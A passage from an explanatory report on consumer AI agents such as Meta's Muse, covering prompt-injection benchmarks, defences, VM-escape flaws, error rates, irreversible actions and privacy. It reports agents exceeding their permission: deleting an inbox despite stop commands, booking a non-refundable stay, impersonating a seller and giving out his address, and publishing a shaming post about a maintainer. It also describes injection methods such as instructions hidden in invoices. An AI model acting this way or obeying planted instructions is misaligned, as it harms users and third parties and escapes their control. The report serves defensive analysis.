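Wardle had not warned Meta, so the flaw was unpatched when the news came out. Meta removed the setting about a day later, and Wardle confirmed the fix on 22 September, according to Columbus. David Singleton of Meta stressed that the flaw was local and did not let anyone attack a Mac remotely.

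Muse users have also had private information exposed without anyone hijacking an agent. In October, researchers accessed 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, some containing internal company documents. Meta then suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*).

These reports show that outsiders found several ways into Muse within eleven weeks of its launch, even though its designers had planned for attacks. None of the reports describes a criminal stealing from a Muse user.

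### How often prompt injection works

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues, was one of the first standard tests. It gave an agent simulated services, including email, travel booking and a bank, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack tests. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. The attacker could hide text in the bill telling the agent to send money to the attacker's account or change the user's password. *AgentDojo* paired each of 16 banking tasks with each of nine attacker goals, making 144 combinations. Software then checked the simulated account to see whether the attack had worked.

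Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect attacks cut this to 8%. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than two years old, and the rates were low partly because the attacks were weak. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, reported on new attacks that its testers and their British counterparts had written for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate against that agent rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one.

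Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. Although only about 3% of the attempts (more than 60,000) got an agent to break a rule, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

In a second, harder competition, attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 worked. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These hidden attacks are a particular problem for agents that work overnight.

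Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can try others. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their methods to each one. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. The new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers tried hard to break it.

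Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for recent models. VentureBeat reported that its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated results by setting and number of attempts. Success rates varied so much with both that a company could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

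Claude Opus 5, released in July, did far better. The Decoder reported that no attack worked in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described in June as the best performer so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

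This is real progress, and the browser result is especially relevant to shopping. But 129 scenarios are too few to show that attacks never work. If attacks worked in 1% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successful attacks about 27% of the time.

It also reveals little about the agents most consumers have. Dots run on OpenAI's models and Muse on Meta's. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included an earlier Gray Swan test of several companies' models. A single attempt worked 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. After 100 attempts, the figures were 63%, 88% and 92%. All three companies have since released newer models, so the gap may have changed, but the choice of model clearly made a difference.

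Meta's bug bounty programme pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection against Muse that affects one user, according to Sheasha. The size of the reward suggests that Meta considers these attacks possible but doesn't expect them to be common.

### Why a 1% success rate is not low

Small risks add up over many attacks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would raise it back to about 63%.

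Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make 1,000 attempts. The attacker could send them all to one wealthy target or send one to each of 1,000 people, which is harder for any single user to notice.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this can matter a lot, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 79% of the time. In the actual test, attackers needed 200 attempts to reach that rate. Presumably they succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while nearly every attempt failed in others. A formula that assumes independence therefore overstates the danger from repeating similar attacks, but it can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure.

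People choosing an agent should ask how often attacks succeed after many attempts, and whether the attackers in testing could adapt. Anthropic tests its browser extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, which is a better guide to the risk than a fixed list of attacks.

### What the defences cost

Training is the least intrusive defence because the user doesn't notice it. Developers show the model many attacks and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI has trained another model to invent the attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one case in which a planted email led OpenAI's browser agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks. Training doesn't guarantee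 that the agent will resist the next attack. It can also make a model too suspicious, so that it refuses to pay a genuine bill from the user's landlord.

Muse uses separate models as filters to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. OpenAI gave its earlier agent, Operator, a monitor that caught 99% of 77 attempted injections in testing, though about one in ten of its alarms was false.

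False alarms get more annoying as people use agents more. If an agent reads 200 emails and pages a day and a filter wrongly stops it on 0.5% of them, the user gets one false alarm a day. Many people would soon dismiss the alarms, as they do other repeated warnings. If the developer makes the filter less sensitive, it will miss more attacks, and determined attackers will look for the ones it misses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke several filters of this kind.

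A more ambitious approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan at all. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the university ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL that does this, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. Suppose the user says "pay the plumber's invoice in my inbox":

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
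2. The second model reads the invoice and fills in the amount and account number. It has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before any payment, it checks the information against a set of security rules.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step. The invoice could still contain a criminal's account number, but the software records that the number came from an email, and a rule can require the user to confirm it before the money goes out. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

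CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without them. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules lead to more requests for approval. The approach works best when the first model can plan the task in advance. That is feasible for paying an invoice, but much harder for finding a better broadband deal, where each step depends on what was on the last web page.

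Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three capabilities in any one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a human or checked in some other reliable way. The third capability is broader than Willison's, since it covers deleting a file or buying a product as well as sending data out.

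Meta's example is an agent that manages email. It could read messages only from trusted senders, which would stop most attacks from reaching it but would also prevent it from handling email from new contacts. Or it could read everything, but send a message only if the recipient is trusted or the user has checked the draft. The second option is more practical, though the check only helps if the user reads the draft.

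Limiting an agent to two properties reduces the risk but does not remove it. Willison objected that an agent without private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can act on it. A shopping agent that knows nothing about its user could follow instructions planted in a review and buy the reviewer's overpriced headphones.

Muse and dots can easily have all three properties at once. Under Meta's own rule, they should not then work unsupervised, but both are designed to work in the background. In October 2025, less than a year before Muse came out, Meta acknowledged that background work would be difficult to fit into the rule, because asking a human can be "disruptive or ineffective". It hoped that other AI systems could eventually do some of the supervising.

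Isolation limits how far an attack can spread. Giving every user a separate virtual machine is expensive, but it meant that NebuSec's attack reached one user's data instead of everyone's. It does little to protect that user, because the attacker is inside the same machine as their emails and conversations.

The isolation between virtual machines can also have flaws. In the weeks before Muse's launch, Meta's engineers found several that could have let someone break out of a virtual machine. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal databases at Meta. Several teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws. An anonymous Meta employee called some of the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach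 was inevitable. Other engineers may disagree, but such a breach would do far more harm than any attack researchers have so far shown against a single user. Meta offers up to $300,000 for reports of virtual machine escapes, its highest bounty for Muse.

Users can apply some of this themselves by giving an agent less access. Cornelißen advises people who build agents to connect only the accounts an agent needs and to grant few permissions, which should expire quickly. A consumer could likewise avoid connecting their bank to the agent that reads their email. The agent could then no longer match receipts to card payments, but a stranger could not use an email to reach their bank data through it.

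### Whether anyone can fully solve it

OpenAI said in its December 2025 post on Atlas that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. The comparison suggests that people could live with the risk as they do with email, where spam filters catch most scams and banks can sometimes recover the money. But an agent may repeat a mistake until its developer fixes it, whereas a person who falls for a scam usually becomes more careful.

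The NCSC similarly concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. It called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with real powers that an outsider can trick into misusing them. It says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

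Opus 5's results are the best evidence against this pessimism. If attacks succeed rarely enough, criminals may find it easier to keep tricking people directly, and the lack of a guarantee would matter less in practice. That seems plausible for small thefts but less so when an agent has access to a large bank account, because it could be worth an attacker's while to spend weeks looking for a message that works.

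The NCSC advises planning for a model that is sometimes fooled. When an agent reads something from an outsider, it should have no more power than that outsider has. An agent reading a stranger's email could draft a reply, but it couldn't open the user's bank records until it had finished with the email and started afresh.

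## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking the agent?

Even without an attacker, an agent can misread a request, make up information or do more than the user wanted. Most wrong orders are just a nuisance because the user can return them, but an agent with access to a bank account or an inbox can also make mistakes that nobody can reverse.

In one early example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it charged his card about $31 for a dozen from the delivery service Instacart. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 261 of the incidents, an AI system did or accessed more than its user thought they had asked for, although most of those 261 involved chatbots and other tools with little autonomy.

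"Find me some eggs" can mean "tell me where they are" or "get me some", so Operator may have picked the wrong meaning. A human assistant who was unsure would probably have asked, especially before spending $31 on a dozen eggs.

### What Meta's employees reported

On 18 November 2026, Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), an investigation into similar problems with Muse. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, many from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds the agent.

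One employee had been asking Muse for weather and tide information for fishing when it added "BTW, two bank updates" and gave him a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees got messages about product orders they had not placed, a childcare request they had not made and career advice they had not sought. One post was about Muse reading messages in the encrypted app Signal, which is more a question of permissions than of made-up content.

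*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) described two more of the posts. In one, Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table, in what the employee called "not my conversation". In the other, an employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. A wallet's approval screen would not prevent such a booking if the agent was logged in to an Airbnb account with a saved card.

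The employees worried that Muse was mixing up different people's accounts. Many of the messages that seemed to contain other people's information were worded as replies to questions the employees had never asked, according to Reuters (quoted in Waldvogel, 2026).

In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave the feedback group another explanation. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and it appeared to be responding with hallucinations, which are false content that a model produces as if it were fact. He wrote that the hallucinations "unfortunately bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) also reports that some people received updates on their supposed Bitcoin balances.

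This explanation is plausible. A model told to contact its user has to write something, even if it has no news. A bank update is the kind of thing a personal assistant might send, and a language model can easily make up realistic numbers. Meta could reduce the problem by letting Muse send nothing when it has nothing to report, though that would bring fewer people back to the app.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made up the bank balances or revealed real ones. Ma wrote that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", which goes further than Reuters did.

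An outsider can't tell from the message alone whether $2,722.58 is a real customer's balance. Meta could check by searching the data the model had received before it wrote the message. If the figure was there, Muse probably leaked it.

Invented balances would be better for privacy than leaked ones, but could still do harm. The employee knew something was wrong because he had never connected a bank. Someone who had connected both accounts would have had little reason to doubt the message, and might have paid a bill with money they didn't have. Ordinary software could prevent this error by copying balances directly from the bank's data and blocking any that the model wrote itself. An invented claim such as "your landlord has agreed to wait until Friday" would be much harder to catch.

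### How common these mistakes are

Two dozen posts are enough to show that Muse makes these mistakes. Several employees described similar messages, which suggests a common cause. But we can't tell how often the mistakes happen without knowing how many people were using Muse and how much. Suppose 24 employees had a problem like this. That would be about one in 800 if 20,000 employees were using Muse, but about one in 20 if only 500 were.

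The posts could also give a misleading picture of ordinary use. A feedback group attracts complaints, and people whose agent works well have less reason to post, though some did. In the week Muse launched, Paul reported that one employee had found it so useful for arranging a honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". Meta also told reporters that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, so some of the faults may never have reached ordinary users.

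On the other hand, people can only report mistakes they notice. An unexpected bank balance is hard to miss, but a user may never learn that their agent overlooked a better hotel. Even a low rate can still affect many people. One in 800 of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by October would be 12,500.

Public databases of AI failures have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people have reported, not how often agents fail. They compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title. Only six appeared in both, so each database probably misses many incidents.

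### How consistent the best models are

Controlled tests measure frequency better because they count successes as well as failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

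The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was not in the top five, scored 93% on a single try but 74% on this measure.

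If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because each often got the same questions wrong repeatedly. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. An agent might therefore order the right coffee every week for months, then get it wrong when the shop changes its page slightly.

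About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, including miscounting objects and misjudging their position. This matters for agents that use websites through screenshots, since they have to see which shoe size is selected and whether the basket contains one pair or two. A connector that sends the order details as text would avoid some of these errors.

The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The models also had no tools, whereas an agent could zoom in on a picture or reopen the basket to check it. But buying something can take dozens of steps, and a single mistake can spoil the purchase.

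Individual people answered the original version of each question correctly only 91% of the time, even though the researchers kept only questions that at least three out of four people could answer. The best models were therefore more accurate than a typical person on a single try. The study did not test whether people were consistent across repeated tries and variants.

More capable models aren't automatically more reliable, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers consistency, how a system copes with unfamiliar conditions, how serious its failures are, and whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. That last ability would be especially useful in a shopping agent, which could ask the user when it is unsure about a shoe size.

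Short tests can also miss errors that build up over time. In Project Vend, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude vending agent that people talked into giving away items and setting prices to zero over three weeks, until the venture went broke. They took advantage of the agent through persuasion, much as they might with an inexperienced shopkeeper. A test of one sale at a time could easily have missed the problem, since a single discount can be sensible. Newer models may be harder to persuade.

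### Choosing the wrong product

An agent can follow its instructions and still make a poor choice. Someone who asks for "a good office lamp" leaves most of the decision to the agent. If the approval screen shows only the lamp the agent picked, the user won't know whether a similar one was available for less.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a simulated shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels and recorded what the models chose. The three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well out of date.

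All three models preferred the top row, but they favoured different columns. The study's estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one of eight identical products about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time. Without bias, it would pick each one 12.5% of the time. Telling a model to ignore position did not help much. The models also tended to avoid products labelled "Sponsored" and to favour those labelled "Overall Pick". When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

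Today's agents may well have different biases. During the study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top. A user's agent could therefore start choosing different products after an update, even if the shop and the user's instructions haven't changed.

Sellers can also influence the choice through wording. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured the value of this influence in money. They showed models two closely matched products, one with an extra sentence in its description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

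At equal prices, each of six kinds of wording led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but their strength differed widely when the product cost more. The weakest lost its advantage at a 1.6% higher price, while the strongest kept its advantage up to 21.4%, so a model could pay about $21 extra for a $100 pair of headphones. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o, so these amounts may not apply to dots or Muse. Jev, a newer model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, resisted most of the wording but still responded to the strongest claims of popularity.

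It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to respond to these sentences. If 10,000 people really chose a product, that is some evidence that it's good. It is harder to justify preferring "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", because both describe the same return rate. Yet this difference in wording had one of the largest effects on price. People are swayed by such wording too, so an agent might not choose any worse than its user would. A simple improvement would be to show the cheapest similar product next to the agent's choice on the approval screen.

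### Mistakes that can't be undone

Someone who overpays for headphones can usually return them, but *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for reversibility. An action is fully reversible only if there is a complete record of how things were before, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Even a refundable order fails this test, because the shop has to cooperate. The buyer gets compensation but may still have to pay for postage and spend time on the return. That is good enough for most purchases, provided the terms of the sale allow it and the buyer notices the mistake before the return period ends. The unwanted Airbnb booking would have been a much smaller problem at a refundable rate, so agents could choose refundable options by default when they cost only slightly more.

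A bank transfer is harder to reverse. If an agent sends rent to the wrong account, the user may depend on the recipient or a bank to return the money, and the recipient may already have spent it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, includes a request to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account. The agent should have questioned this implausible request, but only a lack of funds stopped the transfer.

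Even if the sender can delete a message, the recipient may already have read it, copied it or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put messages to outsiders in the least reversible of their five classes of action.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that can manage email. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began rapidly deleting her inbox, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Wang and colleagues report that the agent kept going despite repeated commands to stop.

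Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* also reported. She had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where her instruction worked. Her real inbox was much larger, and Ahmed linked the failure to "compaction". When an agent's record of its work becomes too long for the model to process, software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", that instruction is no longer in the model's input. A permission setting that blocked deletion would still have worked after compaction.

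The practice inbox was too small for the problem to appear, so the successful trial was falsely reassuring. Users who start by giving an agent a few easy jobs could be misled in the same way, since the failure may appear only when the agent has more to do.

Software companies can make some of these errors reversible. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, and a user can recover them unless the agent also empties the bin. An email service can wait a minute before sending a message. Without such protection, a routine request can have permanent effects. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, to tidy up a computer desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

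It isn't always clear which actions need protection. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals. The disagreements were partly about who could undo an action and whether outsiders might have seen its effects.

### Why irreversible mistakes should set the standard

Suppose an agent places 20 shopping orders and makes one $1,500 rent payment each month, with a 1% chance of getting any one of them wrong. A wrong order costs $5 to fix, while a wrong rent payment is lost completely. The expected monthly loss is $1 from the orders and $15 from the rent. The rent payment is less than 5% of the agent's transactions but accounts for about 94% of the expected loss.

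Eliminating shopping errors would therefore hardly help. The agent could make no more than one mistake in 1,500 rent payments to bring the expected loss from rent down to $1 a month. The $15 monthly average also understates the problem, because each mistake loses a whole month's rent. At a 1% error rate, the user has about an 11% chance of losing at least one month's rent over a year, and many people couldn't afford that.

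To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below one in 1,500, a developer would need about 4,500 independent test payments without a mistake. The tests would also have to resemble real payments, including confusing invoices and landlords who change banks. For comparison, Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model, and even the best model got about 2% wrong.

People also send money to the wrong account. If someone makes this mistake once in 500 payments, an agent that makes it once in 1,000 would be an improvement, even though it falls short of the standard in the example. But the user needs evidence that the agent is better at payments. A high success rate across all its tasks isn't enough, because thousands of correct grocery orders can hide a poor record on a few transfers.

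People can use an agent before it is nearly perfect at everything. Holding grocery orders to the same standard as rent payments would delay a useful product to prevent $5 mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. An agent could reorder coffee freely but require approval before paying someone for the first time or permanently deleting files.

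Regular payments, such as rent, could be safer still. The user could approve the landlord's account number and the amount once, and the bank's software could check both before each payment. If the agent misread either number, the payment would not go through.

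## What does access to messages and social media add?

Access to messages and social media lets an agent read what other people told its user in confidence, send messages and post in the user's name, and contact the people the user knows. A payment card allows none of this. A bad purchase mostly costs the user money, but a leaked secret or a false message can hurt a friend or stranger who never chose to deal with an agent.

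### How Muse read Signal messages

A Meta employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister. The message was in Signal, an app with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. The employee told colleagues that she had not given Muse access to other apps. Paul reported that Reuters then tried to reproduce the problem with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society.

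The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. It did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions from its initial setup instead of Meta's tool for connecting apps. On the phone, it read incoming message notifications. On the laptop, it combined permission to take screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings, which let software operate a computer for people with disabilities.

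Constantin said the same requests failed on an iPhone. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) explained that Apple isolates apps from each other on iPhones, but a Mac user can give an app access to the whole disk.

Signal has to decrypt a message to display it, and Muse read the text at that point, without breaking the encryption. Encryption can't protect a conversation from software that one participant has allowed to see their screen.

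The tests show that Muse could read the messages when asked. The evidence that it also does so unasked comes only from employees' posts.

In early October, after complaints about Muse, Apple said it would flag AI requests for Mac data. In the week Paul's investigation came out, it updated its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use. The update restricted the accessibility route and added permissions for agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). The Mac test may therefore fail on an updated computer, but the update does not protect Android phones.

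Signal responded on 20 November by blocking screenshots of its app on iOS 27, the current iPhone system, and on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to capture the screen. The block is aimed mainly at the agents that Apple and Google build into their own systems. It is on by default, which Klosowski (2026) welcomed in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. Whittaker (2026) called the block incomplete in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* and said that Signal could not yet offer it on Macs.

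Blocking screenshots doesn't stop an agent from reading notifications. An Android user can prevent that by revoking Muse's access to notifications, or by setting Signal to hide message text in notification previews.

### What people think they have allowed

Roberts, Meta's spokesperson, told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The employee was sure she had not granted any such permission, and a colleague found that Muse had access to notifications by default. All three may have been describing the same setup screen. Android normally requires users to turn on notification access themselves, so she could have tapped "allow" without realising that it covered her sister's messages.

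That would technically count as permission, but it is weak evidence of what she wanted. Giving access for one purpose doesn't mean agreeing to others, just as giving a neighbour a key to water the plants doesn't invite them to read your letters.

Agents widen this gap more than ordinary apps do. A smartwatch app uses notification access to copy notifications to the watch, and its user can see what it does with them. An agent can find new uses for the same access, so a setup screen can't list them all. Users can't rely on the agent's own account of those uses either. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* covers a case in which the writer said that Muse had also misdescribed what it was doing.

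The agent could request permission when it needs access, for example before it first opens a Signal conversation. That would be much clearer than a general request during setup, although people would stop reading the requests if they came too often. Whittaker wants app developers to be able to exclude their apps from AI access, including through notifications and stored files. This would protect people who never look at their settings. But it could also stop a blind user from having an agent read their messages aloud, so users should probably be able to override the exclusion.

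### People who never agreed

The employee could withdraw Muse's permission once she knew about it, but her sister couldn't, and had no way of knowing that software run by Meta was reading her messages. If the sister had set her messages to disappear after a day, Signal would have deleted them from both phones, but not from any notes the agent had kept.

An agent that stores information about its user will also store information about other people, such as a friend's diagnosis or a brother's divorce. Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse can build a memory of users' friends, relatives and contacts, and that those people can't opt out.

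Many more people could be affected this way than use the agent. The 10 million people who had set up Muse by October were about 3% of adults in the US and Canada. If Muse users were spread evenly, someone who regularly writes to 50 adults would have about an 80% chance of writing to at least one user. If only one user in ten let Muse read their messages, the chance of writing to at least one of those users would be about 15%. Friendships cluster, so these figures are rough, but exposure is clearly more widespread than use.

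People have always been able to forward a confidential message or gossip about it. An agent also routinely copies messages onto a company's computers, and it can connect a remark in one app with a calendar entry in another. This usually won't harm the sender, but it becomes serious if someone takes over the agent or if the agent repeats the information to the wrong person.

The law gives these people uneven protection. In the UK and the EU, a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data. A user's friend hasn't consented or signed a contract with the company, so the most natural basis is "legitimate interests". This applies when the company needs the data for a genuine purpose and the person's rights don't outweigh that purpose. Meta claimed this basis in 2025 for training AI models on European adults' public posts, and a court in Cologne declined to stop the training.

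Private messages are a harder case because their senders expected privacy. These laws also require a further justification for using information about health or sexuality. A user who keeps notes about friends is usually exempt because the notes are purely personal, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that processes them. Meta now offers Muse in the UK, so regulators there may have to decide how these rules apply to an agent's memory.

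The US has no general federal privacy law. California lets residents ask many businesses what data they hold and have some of it deleted, but a user's friend who doesn't know about the agent has little reason to ask.

### Speaking as the user

In September, a man named Usman asked on Facebook Marketplace whether a keyboard was still available. The reply was "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, and Usman received an address in Toronto. He arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was outside, and got the answer "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he left after about 20 minutes.

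Usman had been talking to Muse. The seller, a technology reviewer called Matt Robb, was out and knew nothing about the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, adds that Muse had accepted low offers without asking Robb and later sent Usman an apology in Robb's name for having "got tied up".

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but said he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. Meta investigated, and at first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb later said that a standing message setting had let Muse arrange the pickup (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*). He had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited.

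Again, the agent had permission to do something its user didn't expect, but this time a stranger suffered some of the consequences. A payment wallet wouldn't have helped, because Robb wasn't buying anything. A better rule would let the agent say whether an item is available but require approval before it accepts a price or gives out an address. The agent should also never claim to be somewhere in person. The model may have produced "Yep I'm here!" because sellers commonly write that, but the agent had no information about where Robb was.

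A label saying that an AI was answering would also have helped the buyer. He might then have asked Robb to confirm before taking his family across town.

Agents are also starting to make phone calls. Pearl (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, reported that Muse had a trial feature for calling on users' behalf, and that Meta had tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge" who made the calls. A user who tells an agent about a medical appointment may not expect a contractor to hear about it.

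Public posts can do more damage because more people see them. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta that had not been hacked posted unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum. Meta treated it as a Sev 1 security incident, a level it uses for major outages and data breaches, according to Harvey (2026) in *This Week in AI*.

A month earlier, an agent had publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected code from the agent, which was built with OpenClaw, because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He later estimated that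 about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward and denied telling it to write the post, but had given it a file of personality instructions that encouraged it to stand its ground. The post put Shambaugh's reputation at risk whether or not the operator directed it. But outsiders can't check how much the operator did, so the case is weaker evidence about what agents do unprompted than it first appeared.

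The OpenClaw agent wrote under its own pseudonym. If a consumer's agent published such a post from that person's account, most readers would assume the person had written it, and a denial might sound like an excuse.

### Scams from an account people trust

Attackers who hijack an agent can use it to deceive its user's friends as well as to steal the user's data. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues emailed university students a link to a site that asked for their password. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger at the same university.

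Students in the mid-2000s were probably more trusting than people are today, but people still trust a message from a friend more than one from a stranger. The researchers only forged the sender's address and knew little beyond who was friends with whom. An agent with access to the real account could reply within an existing conversation, imitate how its user writes and mention details such as last weekend's dinner.

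Writing such messages no longer takes much effort. Heiding and colleagues (2024) had AI systems research 101 volunteers online and write each a tailored phishing email. About 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For generic emails, the share was 12%. The volunteers risked nothing by clicking, and a click is less serious than giving away a password, so this doesn't mean half of people would lose money.

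Even a scam that fools only 1% of people would claim three victims if a hijacked agent sent it to all 300 of its user's contacts. Platforms can catch this fairly easily, since few people write to 300 friends in an hour. A daily limit on how many people an agent can contact without approval wouldn't inconvenience most users, but it also wouldn't stop an attacker who asks one elderly relative for an urgent loan. Such targeted requests are a better reason than mass messaging to require approval for any message about money.

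### How far AI can change people's minds

People could also use agents to change what others believe. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot about politics.

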